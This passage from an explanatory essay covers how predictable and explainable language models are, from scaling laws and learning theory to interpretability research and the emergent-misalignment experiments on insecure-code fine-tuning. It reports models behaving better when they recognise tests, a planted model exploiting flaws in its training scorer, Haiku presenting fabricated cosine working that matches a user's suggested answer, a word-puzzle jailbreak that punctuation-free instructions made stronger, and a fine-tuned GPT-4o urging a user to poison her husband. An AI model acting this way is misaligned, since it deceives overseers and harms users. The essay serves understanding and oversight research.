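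Forecasts of average scores across many tests are more dependable. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues for the finding that trends become clearer when researchers combine dozens of tests, even though individual tests are hard to predict. Only 18 of the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues had a predictable trend. A developer may therefore know roughly how a planned model will do on a broad set of tests but not whether it will have a particular skill, which may be what matters for decisions about safety.

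Training after the text-prediction stage also complicates forecasting. GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after the later training that made it a more helpful assistant, so a forecast based on text prediction could carry over to the finished model. But developers now also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and neither L(N, D) nor L(C) has a term for this training. To forecast its effect, a developer would have to apply the same training to smaller models and check whether the results follow their own trend.

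## Can theory derive a network's behaviour, and are there proofs that it cannot?

Scaling laws extend trends that researchers have already measured. To predict a network's behaviour from first principles, researchers would have to work it out from the network's design, data and training rule alone, without running the network or extrapolating from similar ones. Nobody can do this for a chatbot's answers, but theorists can do it for some simpler quantities, and engineers use a few of the results. Some writers argue that a full derivation is impossible in principle, and several of their arguments rest on mathematical proofs.

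### Order and chaos in random networks

Theory has had one of its clearest successes with very wide networks before training. Their weights are random, and averages over many random numbers are predictable even when the individual numbers are not. Poole and colleagues used this in *Exponential Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks through Transient Chaos* (2016) to calculate what happens to two similar inputs as they pass through the layers.

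Suppose every layer has N neurons, and the software draws each weight from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ²/N. A neuron adds up N weighted signals to get a total h, then passes h through a curved function φ, often tanh, which has a slope of 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Because h is the sum of many random terms, its values across a layer also form a bell curve. A theorist can therefore track the variance of that curve instead of the individual neurons. This variance settles at a fixed value after enough layers.

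Now suppose the network receives a second input that differs slightly from the first. At each neuron, the curved function multiplies the difference by its slope φ′(h), and the next layer's weights mix the results. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two inputs by

χ = σ² × average of φ′(h)²,

where the average runs over the bell curve. If χ is below 1, the inputs become more alike with every layer, and theorists call the network ordered. If χ is above 1, the inputs separate, and the network is chaotic. In this simple version with tanh, the border lies at σ² = 1. Real networks usually add a constant to each neuron's total, which moves the border.

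"Chaotic" has nearly its textbook meaning here, with depth in place of time. The rules are fixed once the software has drawn the weights, tanh keeps the signals bounded, and small differences between inputs grow exponentially with depth. The table shows how far apart two very similar inputs would be after 50 layers.

| χ | Distance after 50 layers, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.4% |
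| 0.98 | 60% |
| 1.02 | 1.6 times |
| 1.25 | 265 times |

The same number helps determine whether the network can learn. To find how each weight affects the loss, the training program works backwards from the output through the same weights and slopes, so each layer also multiplies the squared size of the training signal by about χ. In a network of 50 layers, almost none of the signal reaches the first layer when χ is 0.80, and it arrives hundreds of times too strong when χ is 1.25. Signals survive in both directions only near the border.

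Schoenholz and colleagues tested this in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016). They calculated the depth over which a difference fades or grows substantially, about 1/|ln χ| layers. This depth is between four and five layers at χ = 0.80 and about 50 at χ = 0.98. They found that networks could learn only if they were no deeper than a small multiple of it. An engineer can use this to choose the starting weights of a very deep network.

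The calculation assumes infinitely many neurons per layer and independent random weights. Training soon makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so the result describes the network only at the start of training. Residual connections and normalisation also change how differences grow, though theorists can extend the calculation to some networks with them. The calculation also leaves out the training text, and a trained language model answers differently from an untrained one because of what it learned from that text.

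### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Developers can't afford to train their largest model many times to find the best learning rate, so they would like to find it on a small model. But under the usual set-up, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so a rate that suits the small model may be too high for the large one.

The reason is that coordinated changes to the weights add up, instead of largely cancelling as random weights do. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 signals, each of size 1. Its weights start out random, so most of the sum cancels. But training pushes every weight in whichever direction reduces the loss. If each one moves by 0.001 in that direction, the neuron's total changes by 1. With 10,000 signals, the same movement would change it by 10, so each weight would have to move a tenth as far to keep the change at 1.

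Greg Yang and colleagues developed this reasoning into rules for every layer, known as the maximal update parameterisation or μP. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how it splits the learning rate into two factors,

η = η₀ × width^c,

where η₀ doesn't depend on the network's width and theory supplies the exponent c. In the example above, c is −1 if the training method moves every weight by about η at each step. The developer finds the best η₀ on a small model and uses it for the large one. In a test on Wikipedia text by Yang and colleagues, the best learning rate fell with width under the usual set-up but stayed nearly constant under μP.

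Theory also predicts how the learning rate should change with batch size. One step on a batch of 200 examples, at twice the learning rate, changes the weights in about the same way as two steps on batches of 100. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps therefore often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. For training methods that adjust the step for each weight separately, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

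These rules make large training runs cheaper to plan, but they predict very little about the finished model. They relate two learning rates, but the developer still has to find one of them by experiment. The proof behind μP applies to networks of infinite width, whereas a real network's width is much smaller than the size of its training set. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Some evidence suggests that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly as the width grows, and that these largely determine the best learning rate.

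### The average path of training

As an earlier section described, training on the full set of examples keeps the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) near 2/η while the weights swing back and forth. In 2025, a team again led by Jeremy Cohen found equations for the average path through these swings. They call this path a central flow.

Suppose the weights swing a distance x to either side of their average position, in the direction where the loss curves most. If S is the sharpness, the swings add about ½Sx² to the loss. This extra loss is larger where the sharpness is higher, so on average the weights move in the direction

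−∇L − ½x²∇S,

where ∇ again means the slope. The first term lowers the loss as usual. The second lowers the sharpness, and wider swings make it stronger. If the sharpness rises above 2/η, the swings widen until this term brings it down again. If it falls below 2/η, they shrink and the sharpness can rise.

Suppose that moving one unit along a valley lowers the loss by 1 but raises the sharpness by 50. The two terms cancel when ½x² × 50 = 1, so swings of size x = 0.2 are just wide enough to stop the weights from moving into sharper territory. In a real network, the weights can keep moving in other directions that lower the loss without changing the sharpness.

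Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, report that central flows closely match realistic networks throughout training, for several training methods. For these methods, theorists can replace the jagged path of training with a smooth one and see what the learning rate contributes.

Following the smooth path to the finished network still requires computing the loss and its curvature at point after point, using the real network and the real data, so it is not a shortcut. The equations also assume that every step uses all the examples, whereas language models learn from random batches. They do not explain how the curvature of the loss affects what a model learns, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

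### A proposed theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which 14 researchers published in April 2026, treats these results as early parts of a theory they call learning mechanics. They note that researchers know a network's design, data and training rule, and can record every weight at every step of training. The obstacle to a theory is that these ingredients interact in complicated ways.

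The researchers say the theory should start from a first-principles description of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should cover training, internal representations and final weights together, while being simple, useful to engineers and explicit about where it fails. It would leave out some details, because a complete description would be too unwieldy to use. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly predict totals and averages, and it would prioritise accuracy in typical cases over guarantees for the worst case.

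They offer five bodies of work as evidence that such a theory is on its way:

- **Solvable cases.** Some networks are simple enough for theorists to calculate exactly how they learn.
- **Limits.** Networks often become easier to analyse when their width or depth is infinite, and the results can remain useful at ordinary sizes.
- **Simple laws.** Measurements such as the loss and the sharpness follow regular patterns that theorists can then try to explain.
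- **Training settings.** Theorists can separate the effect of a setting such as the learning rate from the rest of training, as μP and central flows do.
- **Shared behaviour.** Different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The simplest solvable case has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by their product. Suppose the correct multiplier is s, and the weights start out equal and tiny. If the training steps are very short, the product u = ab obeys

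du/dt = 2u(s − u).

At first u hardly grows, because its rate of growth is proportional to u itself. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, u takes about 1.0 unit of time to get halfway to a target of 4, but 3.5 units to get halfway to a target of 1. Larger networks of this kind learn each pattern in the data the way one such pair of weights learns its target, provided the starting weights and the data meet certain conditions. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first, each in a fairly sudden step. Theorists can derive both the jump and its timing for these networks, but the networks only multiply and add, so they can represent only straight-line relationships between input and output.

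Another result identifies a setting that determines how a network learns. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a "student" network of 200 neurons is trained to imitate a "teacher" network of three. They multiplied the student's output by a fixed number. The smaller the number, the more the student's weights have to change. At 0.1, the student's neurons lined up with the teacher's, while at 30 the loss fell but the weights barely moved. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. For years, much of the most exact theory covered only the lazy regime, in which a network keeps its random initial features and learns only how to combine them.

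No method can yet reliably calculate the exponents of a scaling law from the data and the network's design, so forecasts of the loss still depend on measurements. Much of the theory assumes that real networks behave approximately like infinite ones, but nobody has proved this or even stated it precisely. The finding that different networks develop similar internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

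### What the doubters say

Some critics object that decades of effort have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that today's networks are recent, that far more people now study them, and that major sciences took decades to develop. They agree that explaining large language models will be hard, but argue that theories of small parts, such as μP, are useful in the meantime. Other critics say that only a theory of data could explain what models learn. Simon and colleagues think a theory of learning is needed too, because a model's behaviour depends on both the structure of its data and how it learns that structure.

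Others say that low-level theory can't explain high-level behaviour. The paper responds by comparing learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. The paper predicts that people will work alongside AI systems for some time, and argues that human oversight will be easier with a theory that people can read.

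*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, finds the case that some theory will exist stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer says the field has mostly explained things people already knew. Even μP, its main practical success, can be found by experiment or from a simple model similar to the sum of 1,000 signals above. The reviewer also argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside a particular network, and so could not be used to audit one.

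A commenter suggested instead that most of the complexity may be in the data, since such a sophisticated mathematical theory of the learning process explains so little about the best language models. The reviewer replied that data can't be the only factor, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it.

A few days later, the reviewer partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after tracing μP back to the work of Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues on random networks. The reviewer had thought of μP as one brilliant person's invention, but now saw it as part of a tradition whose results build on one another and whose predictions experiments have confirmed. The stronger hope, a theory that explains which features a network learns and why it handles new examples well, still seemed "far from established".

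Theorists can derive how a signal spreads through layers with random weights and how the learning rate should change with the network's width, and both results save engineers work. But they can't derive from a training text how a model will answer a question about that text.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that this gap is more than temporary. Each neuron does simple, fully understood arithmetic. If every step were linear, all the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, but the nonlinear functions between them prevent this. An ability such as recognising cats is spread over many weights and belongs to the network as a whole. Havlík concludes that nobody can analytically derive such abilities from the activity of the neurons, and that the abilities are emergent in the same sense as complex phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology.

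The premises are sound, but they don't establish the conclusion. Physicists derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, even though no single molecule has a pressure. Poole and colleagues likewise started from the rule for one neuron and derived how a whole network with curved functions would behave. Havlík sometimes makes the weaker claim that a network's complexity makes it "practically impossible" to predict when it will gain an ability. That describes the present well, but it doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

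### Is running a system the only way to predict it?

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (2023) gives a more general reason to expect such a limit. He calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to do as much computation as the system itself. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, a brain or computer trying to predict such a system can't compute in a more sophisticated way than the system does, and so can't get the answer with less computation. He concludes that nobody could guarantee that an AI with irreducible behaviour would never do anything bad.

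The principle is a broad, unproven hypothesis, and Wolfram himself limits how far it applies to language models. In most neural networks, data passes through the layers once. He considers this too shallow for irreducibility, which requires results to feed back into the computation repeatedly. A chatbot does feed its text back in, and Wolfram suspects that a suitably expanded version could carry out any computation by writing out every step at great length. But in March 2023 he thought that ChatGPT in practice did almost entirely shallow computation. Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the possibility of computing through written steps matters more than it did then.

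If long answers are irreducible, nobody can predict a model's exact answer with less work than running the model. A model with fixed weights and a maximum answer length still stops within a known number of steps, so its answer to a single question can be found by running it, which may take only seconds. Irreducibility is a more serious limit for someone who wants to know about all possible questions, or about a model that nobody has trained yet.

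Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can predict without tracing every step. For example, under the rule from the first section, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds one, an odd number is always followed by an even one. The anonymous essay *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who works on such theories, describes a hint of something similar in neural networks. It suggests that their complexity may not be irreducible, since many designs learn similar functions from the same data.

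### Undecidable questions

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's results have a given property. This limit, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever print a forbidden word. We could take any program P, switch off its printing, and add an instruction at the end to print the forbidden word. The new program would print that word only if P finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

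The proof relies on programs that can run indefinitely with unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its prompts and answers has finitely many possible prompts, and each answer ends. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out checking its behaviour exhaustively, because a checker could in principle try every prompt and, if the software samples at random, calculate the probability of every possible answer.

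The practical obstacle is the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^24 years to try them all.

An AI agent comes closer to what Rice's theorem covers, because it can write programs, run them and store their results outside the model. The theorem would apply to the general class of such agents if they had unlimited time and memory. With fixed limits on both, every question about an agent's behaviour within those limits would be decidable, although the answer might take far too long to compute. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, we can prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will print nothing else.

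### Can anyone predict a smarter system?

Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that no person can always predict exactly what a system smarter than every person will decide. The proof is by contradiction and does not depend on unlimited computation. A person who could always predict the system's decisions exactly could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than everyone.

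This proof does not require the system to be infinite, so it would apply to a finite model that was smarter than people. Its weak point is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decision must be as smart as the system. Someone with an exact copy of the model, the same prompt and repeatable arithmetic could run the copy under greedy decoding and predict the original's answer word for word, without understanding any of it.

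The argument is more convincing if it concerns people who have to predict the system by thought alone. Running a copy of the system doesn't help when the user doesn't know what input the original will receive next, which is often the case for an agent acting in the world. Even this version of the argument rules out only exact predictions of the system's decisions, not predictions of whether it will reach its goal.

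### The cost of checking every input

The obstacle for finite networks is different, because even a question that a computer can certainly answer may take too long to answer. Many networks use a function called the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each neuron that uses it is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, and a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern produces a forbidden output. But n neurons have up to 2^n patterns, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10^90.

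Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network that produces a certain output only if its input solves the puzzle, so a fast checker for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result applies to finite networks with bounded outputs.

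The result concerns the hardest networks, and many real questions are easier. For example, a neuron might multiply one signal by 2 and another by −3, add the results and subtract 4. If both signals lie between 0 and 1, its total can never exceed −2, so the neuron is always off. Proving this halves the number of on/off patterns to check. If a checker can settle 280 of 300 neurons this way, only 2^20 patterns remain, or about a million.

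The paper that proved the problem hard also used shortcuts to verify properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The guarantees covered every input in a specified range, which no number of test flights could do.

Current methods are far from providing a similar guarantee for a large language model. Such a model has vastly more neurons and uses operations, such as attention, that don't simply switch on and off. A checker also needs an exact definition of what to forbid. A limit of 500 tokens is easy to define exactly, but nobody has written a formula that defines harmful advice.

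### Prediction without a shortcut

All four arguments concern exact answers, and three of them concern only methods that work in every case. Estimating how often a system fails requires neither. Suppose a company draws 3,000 customer prompts at random, and the model handles all of them properly. If the model failed on 0.1 per cent of such prompts, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be only about 5 per cent, so the company can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. This method works equally well for a network of any size, whether or not anyone understands it, and would work even if every answer were irreducible.

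But the estimate holds only while customers keep sending the same kinds of prompts. It does not cover someone who searches for the one prompt in a billion that makes the model misbehave. Showing in the same way that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million successes in a row, and at that rate a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail 100 times a day.

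When even one failure would be too many, developers can sometimes restrict the system instead of predicting its behaviour. If the software limits the model's choice of tokens to "yes" and "no", the answer must be one of the two, although it may be wrong. A company can likewise set its bank account to reject any transfer above £100. An agent may still pay the wrong supplier, but no single payment can exceed £100 as long as the agent can't change the limit.

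## How much of what a model does can its developers explain?

Developers know their language model's code, weights and training objective, and usually the text it learned from. In one sense they can fully explain any answer by listing the billions of multiplications and additions that produced it. But the list would not show which part of the question affected the result, or whether a slightly different question would have led to the same answer.

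Developers mostly lack a concise explanation of why a model does what it does. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model summarising a financial document. Nobody knows exactly why it picks one word rather than another, or why a model that normally gets the facts right sometimes slips. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What developers say

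Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that these systems are grown more than they are built. That comparison somewhat weakens Amodei's claim, since people have long grown plants without fully understanding them. Amodei himself lists economies and snowflakes among the many things we understand in principle but not in detail. Such a gap is more unusual in software that a company makes and sells.

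The further statements Axios collected in September 2026 concern different kinds of ignorance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", referring to AI's effects on the world, not the inside of a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours into AI than into traditional software. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "alignment auditing", which means checking a model for goals its developers did not intend, was "starting to get really hard". Axios's own summary is that the builders can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it, but none of the people it quotes makes that causal claim.

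Amodei, Altman, Mallen and Hubinger all have something to gain. Amodei says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. He also argues that the need for more time is a reason to restrict chip exports to China. Altman made his remark two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, in a preview that also advertised how powerful the product was. Mallen and Hubinger work on the problems they describe.

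But the admission also has a downside for developers. Amodei notes that some businesses avoid these models for high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on their errors, and that the law requires an explanation for mortgage decisions. The admission is also supported by technical papers, which report in detail how much their methods fail to explain.

### Tracing a single answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed methods for explaining a model's output. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one token of the answer.

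The obvious way to begin would be to find out what each neuron does. This fails because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. A network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the imitation had up to 30 million units, which they call features. In simplified form, training minimises

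‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features),

where y is the output of the real blocks, ŷ is the imitation's output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at each token. Many of them have a recognisable meaning, and researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

For each prompt, the researchers then rebuild the model's calculation out of features. The imitation is imperfect, so they add a correction wherever it departs from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. After that, the direct effect of one feature on another is simply

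effect = a × w,

where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of all such effects. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4. They contribute 1 and 1.2, for a total of 2.2. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be only 1.2.

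Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The software discards the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many features and other nodes, and explains four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph did. It may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a person groups similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory case, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that it did this in two steps, rather than simply recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin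 operated alongside this longer route.

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by changing the activity of features inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the model represents the state as an intermediate step.

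### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, and they stress that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Without the corrections for each prompt, the imitation is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest imitation of an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in half of cases. (They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure does not describe ordinary text.)

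The most serious omission is attention. A graph shows what information moved from earlier tokens to later ones, but not why the model attended to it. In one published case, a user gave Haiku a word puzzle whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked how to make one. Haiku began to comply, then refused when it reached a new sentence. Features that mark the start of a sentence seemed to be responsible for the refusal. When the researchers switched those features off but kept the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly still refused, in different words. When they let the attention patterns change as well, it went on complying. The features therefore acted mainly through attention, a step the graph could not show.

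The graphs also can't show why something failed to happen, such as why Haiku did not refuse immediately after writing "bomb". When the researchers studied how Haiku detects unfamiliar names, they had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change its answers. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Tracing also takes a lot of time. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of work even for short, simple prompts, and each graph explains only one token. At two hours per token, a 5,000-token answer from a reasoning model would take 10,000 hours to trace, or about five years of full-time work. Researchers could avoid most of this work by resampling the answer to find its branch points, then tracing only those.

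### Reading words the model has not written

Newer tools are meant to be easier to use on many prompts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of ready-made interpretability tools for its open Gemma models, which Axios describes as the largest open set. DeepMind hopes researchers will use it to find differences between the reasoning a model writes out and its internal state. Training such tools takes a lot of money and effort, so a free set lets outsiders do work that only large companies could otherwise easily afford.

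Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a different tool in July 2026, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state would alter the network's final state at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. To read a hidden state h, they calculate

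softmax(W J h),

where W is the table the model already uses to turn its final state into logits. (The full formula also rescales the numbers before applying W.) The output is a ranked list of words that this state tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model is generally ready to say from what happens to come next in one text.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted to five, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, the lens revealed a bug in code and the biological function of a protein. When the researchers suppressed the part of the hidden state that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which suggests that these unwritten words play a part in the calculation.

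The lens has large blind spots. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the region it reads. It therefore favours whatever the model could easily put into words. (*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the work, mentions headlines claiming that Anthropic had found consciousness. The researchers compare the lens's contents with the thoughts people can report, but take no position on whether models have experiences.)

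### Has looking inside predicted anything?

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something researchers have not yet seen. In the bomb puzzle, for example, if Haiku tends to refuse at the start of a new sentence, telling it not to use punctuation should delay the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues added this instruction, and the puzzle became somewhat more effective at tricking Haiku.

In another test, Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and the user claimed to have got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine. Its written working looked normal, but the graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. If so, changing the user's answer should change the working so that it ends at the new number, and it consistently did. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Haiku reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. However,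 someone who had never looked inside the model could have discovered the same weakness by changing the suggested answer.

Answers alone are less informative if a model behaves differently during tests. In some of the safety tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that a tester reading only its original answers would have missed. But altering a network's internal state can also produce behaviour that would not normally occur, so it is uncertain how often the unaltered model would act this way in real use.

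Researchers can test their tools more strictly on models in which they have planted problems. One such model had learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 short chats that Lindsey and colleagues tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the chat format from the same messages. Suppressing this and similar features cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. Yet the model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes ran mainly through other connections, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

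Amodei describes a harder version, in which one team planted a flaw and others had to find it. He says some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Searching the training data could also reveal the goal, so the exercise doesn't show how much looking inside the network contributed.

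Simple methods have sometimes done better than features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features much as the imitation network does. When the team tried to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, detectors built from features did worse than a linear probe, which just multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. The gap was clearest on kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept and found that putting the request in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that altered the network.

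A linear probe also uses information from inside the network, so DeepMind's result shows that internal evidence can be useful even in a form nobody understands. A probe can flag a prompt as potentially harmful, but people can't check why.

### Explaining and predicting

Scientists in older fields have also predicted things they could not explain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how astronomers made predictions for a thousand years with epicycles, a scheme of circles upon circles, without understanding why the planets move as they do. By contrast, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations predicted the shape of nerve signals and also explained it as the result of sodium flowing into the cell and potassium flowing out. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the structure of proteins very accurately but offers no explanation that a person can follow.

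OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which extended a curve from smaller models, was closer to epicycles than to Hodgkin and Huxley.

Researchers can also sometimes explain a behaviour without being able to predict it. They can draw an attribution graph only after the model has produced its token, and the corrections and attention patterns in it are specific to that prompt. They can't use the Dallas graph to predict whether Haiku will get a different question about Texas right. Baherwani and colleagues' explanation of sudden jumps in skill has a similar limit, because they needed a copy of the model from after the jump.

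Amodei argues that developers "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions that nobody intended, because they don't understand a model's internal mechanisms. This is too strong for failure rates in ordinary use, which developers can estimate by random sampling as long as future prompts resemble past ones. But that assumption is most likely to fail for unintended harmful behaviour. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, passing a thousand tests is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

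In such cases, an explanation could support predictions that a track record can't, because a mechanism may still operate in conditions that nobody has tested. The prediction about punctuation worked this way, and it required an account of only the part of Haiku that affected the refusal.

Ruling out a danger is harder than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. A graph that reveals a dangerous mechanism is useful even if it leaves out most of the network, but failing to find one in such a graph is only weak evidence that none exists. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3 per cent of the medium-sized model's concepts at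 most.

Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To know whether its tools can do this, the company would have to know how many problems they miss, and researchers can count missed problems directly only in models where they planted the problems themselves.

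## Which behaviours surprised developers, and could they have been foreseen?

The most closely studied surprise came from an experiment rather than a product. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, wanted to know how well language models can describe themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that they first trained models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50 per cent chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The models then described their own approach as "bold", although the examples contained no words like "risk".

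### A model trained on insecure code

The team next fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code, which means they continued training the finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a simple programming request with an answer that left the program open to hackers. None of the examples pointed out the flaw.

As expected, the model then wrote insecure code. It rated the security of that code at 15 out of 100, and its own alignment (how well its goals match human values) at 40. The alignment score made the researchers suspicious, so they asked the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. But when they asked harmless questions, it sometimes praised the Nazis or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to poison him.

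The model gave clearly misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. ("Emergent" here means that the training did not aim at it, not that it appears suddenly as models grow.)

In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described three comparisons that narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a reason such as teaching showed practically none. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on the answer harming an unsuspecting user. The third comparison was with a jailbroken model, one fine-tuned to go along with harmful requests. The insecure-code model, by contrast, mostly refused such requests but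 gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

The effect also varied with the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 showed it more often. GPT-4o mini didn't show it at all unless the researchers asked for code, so a team that tested only the small model to save money could easily have missed it.

In GPT-4o, though, the misalignment was not hard to find. At a rate of 5.9 per cent, someone asking 50 such questions would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no misaligned answer. The difficulty was thinking to ask a code-writing model what it wished for. A model that the researchers trained to write insecure code only after a certain trigger would have been harder to catch, because its other answers were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

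### What changed inside the model

Evans offers a tentative explanation. A helpful assistant would rarely give a novice dangerous code without a warning, but a malicious one might. Each training step makes the insecure answers more probable, and making the assistant slightly more malicious is one way to do that. The model could have learned to be malicious only when writing code, but no training example rewarded it for behaving well elsewhere.

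Researchers at OpenAI reported evidence for a similar explanation in June 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, their work suggests that a model learns many personality types from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice strengthens a "misaligned persona". Further fine-tuning could reverse the change.

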